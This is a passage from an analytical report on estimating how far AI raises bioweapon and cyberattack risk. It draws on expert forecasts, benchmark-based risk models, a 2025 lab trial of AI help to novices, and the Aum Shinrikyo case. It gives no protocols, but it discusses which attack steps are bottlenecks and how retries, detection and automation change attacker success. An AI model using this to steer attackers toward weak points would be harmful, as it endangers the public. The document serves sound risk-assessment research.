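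Righetti says the forecasts were especially sensitive to whether screening of orders was mandatory. Even without mandatory screening, the median expert gave graduates only a 10% chance of getting the restricted material they needed. He treats this figure as too low for his purposes because the question covered all graduates, not only those able to do the laboratory work. For example, if a strong safeguard cut the 26% for people without PhDs in his model to 2.6%, the yearly chance in the AI scenario would fall from 1.14% to 0.33%, and most of the remaining risk would come from people with PhDs.

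### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

Righetti's AI scenario begins with a trial that closely resembles the step he wants to estimate. Most AI tests are less like the real task. A benchmark, for example, gives a score on a set of puzzles, and someone has to judge how much a model with that score would help a criminal.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses test results to estimate the chance that attackers complete one step of a cyberattack on a large company, the creation and use of malicious software. The tests came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance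 of completing the step without AI. For each puzzle, the experts then estimated the group's chance if it had an AI system that could reliably solve that puzzle but no harder ones.

With the models available around the end of 2024, the estimated chance of success at this step rose from 25% to between 30% and 35%. With a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, it rose to between 40% and 65%. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, its overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second. Even a perfect AI system could only multiply the overall chance by four, by raising this step from 25% to 100%.

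The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the puzzles showed. One group thought that AI able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited technical skills. The other thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that using AI well is itself a rare skill. For the second-hardest puzzle, the first group's answers were between 55% and 60% and both answers from the second group were 33%, so the average of 48% wasn't close to any expert's answer.

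These numbers come from only five experts. Seven finished, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder. The study is more useful for finding the disagreement than for its percentages. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark wouldn't settle whether puzzles resemble attacks, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real work, such as trials that measure uplift directly.

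SaferAI later built a full method around this kind of estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing scenarios that represent a large part of the risk, each with a type of attacker, target and attack method. They then calculate yearly harm as attempts × chance of success × damage per success, much as Anterola and colleagues do, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. As in other chain models, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step.

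The analysts first estimate each part of the risk without AI. They then choose a benchmark or other test as an indicator and ask experts how each part would change at different scores. The experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons and revise their answers, but they don't have to agree. A Monte Carlo simulation combines their ranges. The aim is to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that damage will exceed $1 billion a year."

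The formula treats each step as either a success or a failure and counts harm only when every step succeeds. It therefore omits the damage done by an intruder who steals some data and then gets locked out. Analysts could add partial success as a separate outcome with its own damage, but they would have to estimate many more numbers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using a standard list of 14 attacker tactics for the steps. In seven of the nine, AI at the level of 2025 raised the estimated damage, and AI that could do everything in the benchmarks raised it much further. More attackers, more attempts and more damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and better odds of success were not the main source. The results showed no consistent pattern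 in whether AI helped weak attackers more than strong ones.

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine scenarios. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts' estimates of the odds of success were close to the human ones. They often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers, and they were more confident than the humans. Because this comparison covered only one scenario, it doesn't show that the simulated experts are reliable in the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

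Cyber models are much easier to check than biology models because cyberattacks happen all the time. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage barely changes, analysts will see that it was wrong. In biology, an estimate of a 1% yearly chance could be five times too high or too low, and analysts would still expect decades without an attack.

### Which input drives the spread?

| Input | Righetti's biological model | SaferAI's cyberattack models |
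|---|---|---|
| Number of possible attackers | Measured in the US, then scaled up | Threat reports and past cases, with expert review |
| Attempt rate | Judgement, with rates borrowed from other violence | Threat reports and past cases, with expert review |
| Success without AI | Judgement, with rates borrowed from other skilled work and crimes | Threat reports and past cases, with expert review |
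| Effect of AI | Hypothetical trial result, plus judgement | Measured benchmark scores, converted by judgement |
| Harm per success | Borrowed from natural epidemics | Threat reports and past cases, with expert review |

Righetti attributes the width of his baseline range mainly to the attempt rate among biology PhDs and to the small chance of a gigantic epidemic. His ranges for the individual inputs support this. The attempt rate for PhDs has a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3 per million, while the ranges for laboratory success and for the number of people are each only tenfold. The chance of an epidemic has a fourfold range, and the chance of avoiding capture has a 2.5-fold range.

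If these inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, the top of the 90% range for the PhDs' yearly chance is about 360 times the bottom. A perfect trial that showed exactly how many PhDs could do the laboratory work would reduce this ratio only to about 220, while learning the exact attempt rate would reduce it to about 40. For yearly deaths, the size of the epidemic adds as much uncertainty as the attempt rate does.

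Similarly, the cyber experts' estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of how it would change the odds of success. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of people who might try has no such simple limit.

Laboratory trials and benchmarks are still worth running because they can show whether AI changes the odds at a step. They measure what people can do, but they don't measure how many people want to develop a weapon. Righetti expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate than the other inputs, though he thinks government agencies may be able to narrow the estimate using private information.

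## Which steps has AI been shown to help with?

Researchers have measured AI's effect on people at two of the broad steps, planning and making. The main evidence on making comes from a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Participants with access to AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those with only the internet. Some readers took this as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real obstacle, while others thought the AI models of the time weren't good enough.

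Earlier studies had mostly tested what people could write. In 2024, for example, RAND had teams plan mock biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a chatbot. Hong and colleagues report that the few earlier studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so the trial tested how much the models could help people, not how well safeguards work.

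The trial had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and used only low-risk materials. Staff gave participants safety training but no technical training. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

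The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small amounts of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
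|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the interval is roughly the range of true ratios that would fit the data. Every interval includes 1, the ratio if AI made no difference. But three of the six also include 2, a doubling of the success rate, and the interval for producing a virus runs from a moderate drop in the success rate to more than a tripling.

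The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the observed one about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a gap that passed the cut-off. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. However, Hong and colleagues ran several comparisons without adjusting for their number, and they tested only for an effect in AI's favour, which makes the cut-off easier to pass. This is therefore moderate evidence that AI helped with one task.

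### Why better odds at each task didn't add up

The AI group did better at two of the three core tasks, but slightly fewer of its members completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, attributes this mainly to small numbers. Because participants had to pass every task, only about 6% completed the set, and one or two lucky people could change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

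The results also show that multiplying average success rates can be misleading. Far more people in both groups completed all three core tasks than this method predicts, and people with AI had no advantage. Multiplying each group's rates predicts that 2.0% of people with AI and 1.2% of people without it would complete all three, a 1.6-fold advantage for AI.

This happened because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. The trial's design partly caused this, since participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. But they received the DNA needed for the virus task whether or not they had passed the DNA task, and people who passed one of those two tasks were still more likely to pass the other. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed the whole core set. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus but only four completed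 the set. AI may have helped some people through one hard task without making them good enough to pass the other, but the numbers are so small that the difference between the groups could easily be luck.

Eleven more people in the AI group than in the internet group succeeded at growing cells, but this was the easiest of the core tasks, and most people who passed it got stuck on other tasks. Assembling DNA was one of the two bottlenecks, and AI didn't visibly help with it.

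### What the trial could and couldn't detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more people to complete the core set, 18.8% of those without AI and 40.4% of those with it. Subject experts and superforecasters separately predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have detected it about three quarters of the time.

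By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. This trial already cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to Righetti's account for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Righetti, whose risk model appears in the previous section, helped run the trial.

The forecasters were much too optimistic about how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't show that they were wrong about AI's relative effect. They predicted that AI would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. That 15-point gain is far above the trial's 95% interval for the difference, which runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But it is also a 2.25-fold increase, and the interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62. In a chain model, the ratio multiplies the overall chance of success. So the trial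 makes a large absolute gain from the AI of mid-2025 very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled the chance of completing this part of the work.

The trial's absolute result matters for models like Righetti's. His AI scenario assumes a gain of 10 percentage points for graduates, which lies outside the trial's interval, so the AI of mid-2025 probably fell short of that scenario, at least for these tasks. The comparison is rough because the trial had different tasks, was shorter and involved mostly undergraduates. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat because of the result.

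Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). This is higher than the 0.79 in the table because the model uses the results of every task, most of which favoured AI, and so depends less on the nine people who finished.

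The model's estimate of AI's effect on the chance of passing all three core tasks is much lower than the near tripling given by cubing the 1.42. One likely reason is that people who can pass all three are already quite skilled and have less room to improve. Another is that AI did worse than average on one of the tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

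People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller stages, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them, all but the final stage of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because nobody can pass a late stage of a task without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over into later stages. Even so, the pattern suggests that AI was good at getting beginners started. Whether that matters outside the trial depends on what happens to people who get most of the way and keep trying.

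### Wrong advice in the DNA task

Until late 2026, the poor results in assembling DNA seemed to support the view that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. People seemed to have known what to do and then failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. Many participants had asked for several sets of materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Others had used the right materials with a method that couldn't work. People could make both decisions at a computer, where AI should have been most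 useful.

| Stage of the DNA task (AI group) | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Asked for materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 29 (48%) made both choices correctly, and only those 29 reached the hands-on work with any chance of success. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original figures, which counted 56 people. Making both choices correctly was therefore almost as hard as the bench work.

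If better advice had led all 60 to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, doubling the whole group's success rate from 16% to 32%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%".

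The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice, which Hong and colleagues had also noticed. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but weren't much quicker to request the right ones. Beginners often can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, so the AI may just have led them to wrong answers sooner.

Wrong advice helps to explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group, but not why the task was hard, since only 18% of people without AI succeeded. The table covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet group made the same wrong choices. If just as many did, the AI models were no worse than searching the web. If fewer did, bad advice may have cancelled out real help elsewhere in the task.

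### Newer models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. The second improvement could matter a lot for beginners, who often don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial on this scale with 2026 models, and people who get correct advice would still have to do the bench work.

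Other tests also suggest that AI can help with work done at a computer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, examines results from many biology benchmarks. It finds that many of the tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, but that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether AI agents can recreate design tools whose developers publish only part of how they work, sometimes to prevent misuse. If they can, withholding details protects less than developers hope. The agents work alone, so the test doesn't measure how much they would help a person.

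In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet, using biology questions and problems that can be solved at a computer. The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, and its lower end is about the same as the top of Hong and colleagues' range.

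The contrast between these two studies is probably the best single piece of evidence on where AI helps. The comparison is imperfect because the people, tasks and models differed. The 4.16 figure is also a ratio of accuracy on test questions, not of success rates at a step, so it shouldn't be used in a chain model. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because AI can supply the whole answer to a written question, while a laboratory task also requires someone to ask for help at the right moment, spot a bad suggestion and do the work.

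In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more weren't clearly more successful. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

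Righetti thinks trials like this may underestimate what AI can do outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it well, and other companies may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. An attacker with a year would have more time to learn than someone in an eight-week study. But participants received pay, a working laboratory and all their supplies, which few attackers would have.

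The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a future repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. Given that result, they forecast only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. One possible explanation is that beginners account for only part of the risk. If they accounted for a quarter of it and their chances rose fivefold, the total would double. The forecasters may instead have doubted that success in a trial carries over to the rest of an attack.

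### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who think AI adds little to the risk often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If lacking this skill is the main obstacle, even perfect written advice can't help a beginner much. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, supports this view with historical evidence. State programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff but still struggled to turn published science into working weapons. Some practitioners Olvera interviewed also see hands-on skill as the main obstacle.

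The history is good evidence that money and documents weren't enough in the past. It is weaker evidence that those groups failed because they lacked skill, since they also suffered from secrecy and bad management, and often wanted to make weapons on a large scale. None of them had an assistant that could answer questions about a failed experiment at any hour. Secret projects that worked may also be missing from the record.

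Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in 2025 that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They pointed to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. Such cases show that determined amateurs sometimes succeed, but not how often, because people who try and give up rarely make the news. Making explosives also differs from growing a pathogen, which has to be kept alive.

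Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), biologists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one. They estimate that learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

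As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite their own experience, about 60 years between them, and the large number of people who learn laboratory work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international genetic engineering contest. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills, which some sceptics seem to doubt. But most of those students had teachers, colleagues and institutions that paid for their mistakes. An attacker working in secret would lack most of that support, so the figures are better evidence of how hard the skills are than of how hard they are to learn alone.

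The laboratory trial is better evidence on whether people can learn without a mentor, and it offers some support to each side. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. That counts against the idea that such skills can't be learned from a screen, though the beginners may have learned much of what they needed from video rather than text.

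Producing the virus looks more like a real barrier. Even among people who had already grown cells, only about 21% succeeded without AI and 26% with it. However, they had limited time, since the whole trial came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. In the DNA task, only 41% of the people who had made the right decisions succeeded at the bench. Hands-on work was therefore a substantial obstacle in that task, but a much smaller one than the original figures suggested.

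Much of the remaining dispute is about which skills an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues could be right about how quickly people learn the basics but wrong that the basics are enough. The trial can't settle this, because participants made a harmless virus that Active Site describes as simpler than some others, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A trial that gave everyone the correct decisions and varied only the help at the bench could at least measure the hands-on part separately. It might also reduce the influence of prior opinions, which may matter here because SecureBio published both the reanalysis and the argument against the tacit knowledge barrier, and Mak helped write both. The counts from the notebooks, however, don't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

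### If machines did the bench work

Automated laboratories could make part of this dispute irrelevant. Robots do the physical work on instructions from a computer, so customers don't need hands-on laboratory skill, but they still need to choose the right experiment and understand the results.

Companies have started to test whether AI can carry out this kind of work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a laboratory workflow on harmless organisms by itself. The test took place entirely in simulation, without the spills and unexpected deaths of organisms that can happen in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI has to interpret raw experimental data, including messy data that rarely appears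 in published papers. Interpreting such data is close to what Jia and colleagues call recognising common failures, one of the skills that sceptics expect AI to find hard.

The DNA task gives a sense of how much automation could matter. Suppose a machine had raised success at the bench from 41% to 90% (the 90% is invented). With the choices people actually made, 26 of the 77 (34%) would have succeeded. If AI had also led all 60 people who asked for materials to the right choices, 54 (70%) would have succeeded. Either improvement alone would roughly double the success rate of 16%, and the two together would more than quadruple it.

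Automation would also create new chances to stop an attacker. Someone who sends work to a commercial laboratory has to get past its operator, who can check the order, ask who the customer is and keep records. In a chain model, the bench work gets easier, but acquiring access gets harder and the risk of detection may rise. The effect on the overall chance of success depends on how carefully operators check. If they checked nothing, automation would remove a barrier that currently stops many beginners.

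### Who gains most?

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argues that people with some training gain more from AI than complete beginners do. He reasons that they know enough to ask good questions and notice bad answers, but still have gaps that AI can fill. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI seems to help trained scientists more than it helped the participants in their study.

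The trial provides almost no test of this claim. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on success in growing cells. Contrary to the claim, they estimated that AI helped less as experience increased, but the uncertainty was large enough to include a real effect in either direction. The participants were also too similar in experience. They averaged about 5 on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

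Reasoning ability had a clearer effect on success. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning, a fairly large difference, had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully. The AI group had about the same advantage over the internet group. Again, there was no sign that AI helped one kind of person more than another.

Moulange's claim seems plausible if "gain" means percentage points, because help with one weak step adds the most points to the overall chance of success for someone who can already pass the other steps. If so, the trial's modest results for beginners are not very reassuring, because beginners may be the wrong people to study. But it would also mean that AI does less than people fear to increase the number of possible attackers.

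Testing the claim would require a laboratory trial with trained people, which Righetti expects to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Estimates of how much AI helps people with a biology degree or doctorate do hands-on work therefore still rest mostly on judgement, even though these people account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

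### The evidence at each step

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking two questions about any safety test, namely what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports. The table applies these questions to the broad steps of a biological attack. "Argued" means people have given reasons or estimates without measuring AI's effect on people at that step.

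| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measured, on paper only | RAND's 2024 study found no significant effect on written plans; nobody tested whether the plans would work |
| Acquiring | Argued | Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials |
| Making: decisions at a computer | Measured | Zhang and colleagues found large gains for beginners on test problems; wrong advice limited the gains in the 2025 laboratory trial |
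| Making: hands-on work by beginners | Measured, with wide uncertainty | Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold gain at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Making: hands-on work by trained people | Argued | Moulange expects larger gains than for beginners |
| Making: combining the tasks into one project | Unknown | Participants in the 2025 trial did each task separately |
| Delivering | Unknown | No trial has tested people at this step |
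| Avoiding detection | Argued | Righetti assumed that AI would make no overall difference |

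## What changes when an actor can fail and try again?

The beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial could repeat a task as often as they liked, and those who grew cells successfully typically needed three or four attempts. In a simple chain model, each step gets one try and the first failure ends the whole attempt. That model fits laboratory work poorly, because people there expect failures and try again.

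Repetition can mean that one actor restarts the whole attempt, that one actor repeats only the failed step, or that many actors each make an attempt. These change the odds by very different amounts.

### Starting again from the beginning

If N independent attempts each have a chance P of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. When P is 0.1%, a hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance, and a thousand give 63%. Restarting from scratch after each failure therefore raises a small chance of success slowly, and it is hard to imagine anyone secretly making even a hundred complete attempts at a weapon of mass destruction.

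A hundred attempts by the same actor aren't independent, because the actor brings the same skills, equipment and mistaken ideas to each one. Suppose one actor in a hundred has a 10% chance of success per attempt, and the other 99 have no chance at all. The average chance per attempt is 0.1%. If a hundred randomly chosen actors try once each, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds. If one randomly chosen actor tries a hundred times, the chance is only 1%, and more attempts would barely raise it, because they help only if that actor happens to be the capable one.

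But people learn from failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. If each failure doubled the chance of success at the next attempt (an invented and generous rate), ten attempts starting from 0.1% would give a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% without learning. The forecasters in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues seem to have expected some learning. They gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work within three months and a 7% chance within a year, but four three-month periods at 0.8% each would give only about 3.2%. The authorities can learn too, which is why Mueller expected later attempts to get harder.

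### Repeating the step that failed

Most people who fail at one step don't throw away everything they have done so far. Let p be the chance that a single try at the step succeeds, let h be the detection risk after each failed try, and let Q be the chance of passing the step before getting caught. The actor may pass on the first try, with probability p. Otherwise the actor may fail without getting caught, with probability (1 − p)(1 − h), and is then back in the original position with the same chance Q. So

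Q = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)Q

and solving for Q gives

Q = p / (p + h − ph)

If h is 100%, every failure ends the attempt, so Q equals p, as in the ordinary chain model. If h is zero and p is above zero, Q is 100%, because someone who can retry forever at no risk eventually succeeds, however incompetent they are.

The table applies the formula to ten invented steps, first with a 20% chance per try and then with 40%, as if AI had doubled the chance of success on every try.

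| Detection risk after each failed try | Overall chance at 20% per try | Overall chance at 40% per try | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no retries) | About one in ten million | About one in ten thousand | 1,024 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 25% | 7 |
| 1% | 68% | 86% | 1.3 |

The steps in the 20% column are equally hard in every row, but allowing fairly safe retries raises the overall chance of success from one in ten million to about two in three.

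An actor with a 20% chance of success per try fails four times, on average, for each success, so ten such steps involve about 40 failures. If each failure carries a 1% risk of getting caught, the actor usually finishes all ten steps, but at 10% the actor almost always gets caught first. Doubling the chance of success per try cuts the average from 40 failures to 15, which hardly matters if failures carry almost no risk but matters a lot if they are dangerous.

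Uplift therefore multiplies the chance of success most when retries are few or dangerous. In percentage points, however, doubling the odds of every try adds only 0.01 points when there are no retries, 21 points when h is 10% and 19 points when h is 1%. The gain peaks at about 33 points when h is near 4%, so AI adds the most percentage points for an actor who can survive a handful of failures but not dozens.

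Retries also weaken the rule that doubling the odds of one step doubles the odds of the whole. If AI doubles the chance per try at one of the ten steps, the overall chance doubles when there are no retries, but rises by only 22% when h is 10% and by 2.5% when h is 1%. The rule still holds if "the odds of the step" means the odds of eventually passing it. The 2025 trial measured roughly this, since participants could retry for eight weeks. Adding retries to the trial's success rates would therefore count the same retries twice.

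Retries can also change which step is the bottleneck. Suppose each try at any of ten steps has a 20% chance of success, and nine of the steps allow retries with a 1% detection risk, while the tenth allows only one try. The overall chance of success is 14%. Doubling the odds at the single-try step raises it to 28%, while doubling the odds at all nine of the others raises it only to 17%. An analyst looking for the step where AI help would matter most should therefore consider which steps an actor can't repeat, as well as which are hardest. Delivery may be one that can't be repeated, because a failed release may use up the weapon or alert the police.

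### What a retry costs

Under the formula, the actor can retry until success or arrest, but real actors can also run out of money. If the ten-step actor has a 20% chance per try, can afford only three tries at each step, and is never caught, the overall chance of success is 0.08%. With five tries per step it is 1.9%, and with ten it is 32%. Doubling the chance per try to 40% raises those figures to 8.8%, 45% and 94%. The same uplift therefore multiplies the overall chance by more than 100 for the actor with three tries per step, but only by about three for the actor with ten.

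A longer project is also riskier, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose each try takes two weeks, and every two weeks carries a 1% risk of detection. The actor with a 20% chance per try needs about two years on average and has a 61% chance of finishing uncaught. At 40% per try, the work takes about one year and the chance rises to 78%. If the project also includes a year of waiting, for deliveries or for something to grow, those figures fall to 47% and 60%. AI that improves the odds of each try doesn't shorten the waiting, but it does shorten the part of the work during which people get bored or frightened and give up. That may matter more than the detection risk if, as Righetti estimated, few people would persist for a year.

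The essay by eurydicelives makes a version of this argument. It lists "iteration and reorders" among the things an attacker must do without getting caught, and says that a meaningful failure rate over many steps compounds in time, money and exposure. This is a better argument than multiplying one-try probabilities. But the essay says only that multiple steps fail more than 10% of the time, and a rate close to 10% would barely hinder someone who could retry. An actor who faces ten steps that each fail 10% of the time, with a 10% risk of detection after each failure, still has about a 90% chance of overall success. The argument needs steps that fail much more often, or failures with much worse consequences. The essay gives a reason to expect the latter: one contamination can wipe out months of progress, forcing the actor to repeat several steps instead of one.

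Retrying a step also requires knowing that it failed. If a lock has ten dials with five positions each, and every dial clicks when it reaches the right position, opening it takes at most 50 turns. If the dials are silent and the lock opens only when all ten are right, there are nearly ten million combinations to try. Similarly, a weapons developer who can test the result of each step can fix failures one at a time, while one who finds out only at the end, when nobody falls ill, doesn't know which step to fix.

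### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case of terrorists who kept trying is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The fullest account is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study first published in English in 2011. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, several of them on death row.

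As far as investigators can tell, the biological programme never harmed anyone. In 1990 the cult made enormous quantities of what it believed was a toxin and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the authorities didn't notice. The cult stopped, then started again in 1992 with a different agent. That attempt failed, and so did another after it changed the form of the product. It then went back to the first agent, which also failed again.

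The cult's doctor wrote to Danzig that the 1990 spraying could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series of attacks, or, because the liquid wasn't toxic, as no attack at all. Forty independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have had a 98.5% chance of at least one success, but if the doctor was right about the liquid, none of the sprayings could have succeeded.

The cult couldn't tell which step had failed. When it tested its product on mice, they showed no sign of poisoning, but some of them died, and the doctor thought this left room for doubt. One member fell into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms, which was strong evidence that the product was harmless. The head of the programme blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed the bacteria. Danzig and colleagues list five possible causes for the first failure and can't choose between them even with hindsight.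 Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had. If so, the cult kept retrying the last step, spraying, when it had already failed at the first, obtaining a dangerous organism.

The chemical programme had the same leaders, the same money and many of the same bad habits, but its attacks killed people. The doctor supplied a list of twelve chemical attacks between November 1993 and the spring of 1995. The fourth and the eleventh, which was the attack on the Tokyo subway, together killed about 20 people and injured thousands. In between, the cult changed what hadn't worked. For example, when one delivery vehicle failed, members built a better one.

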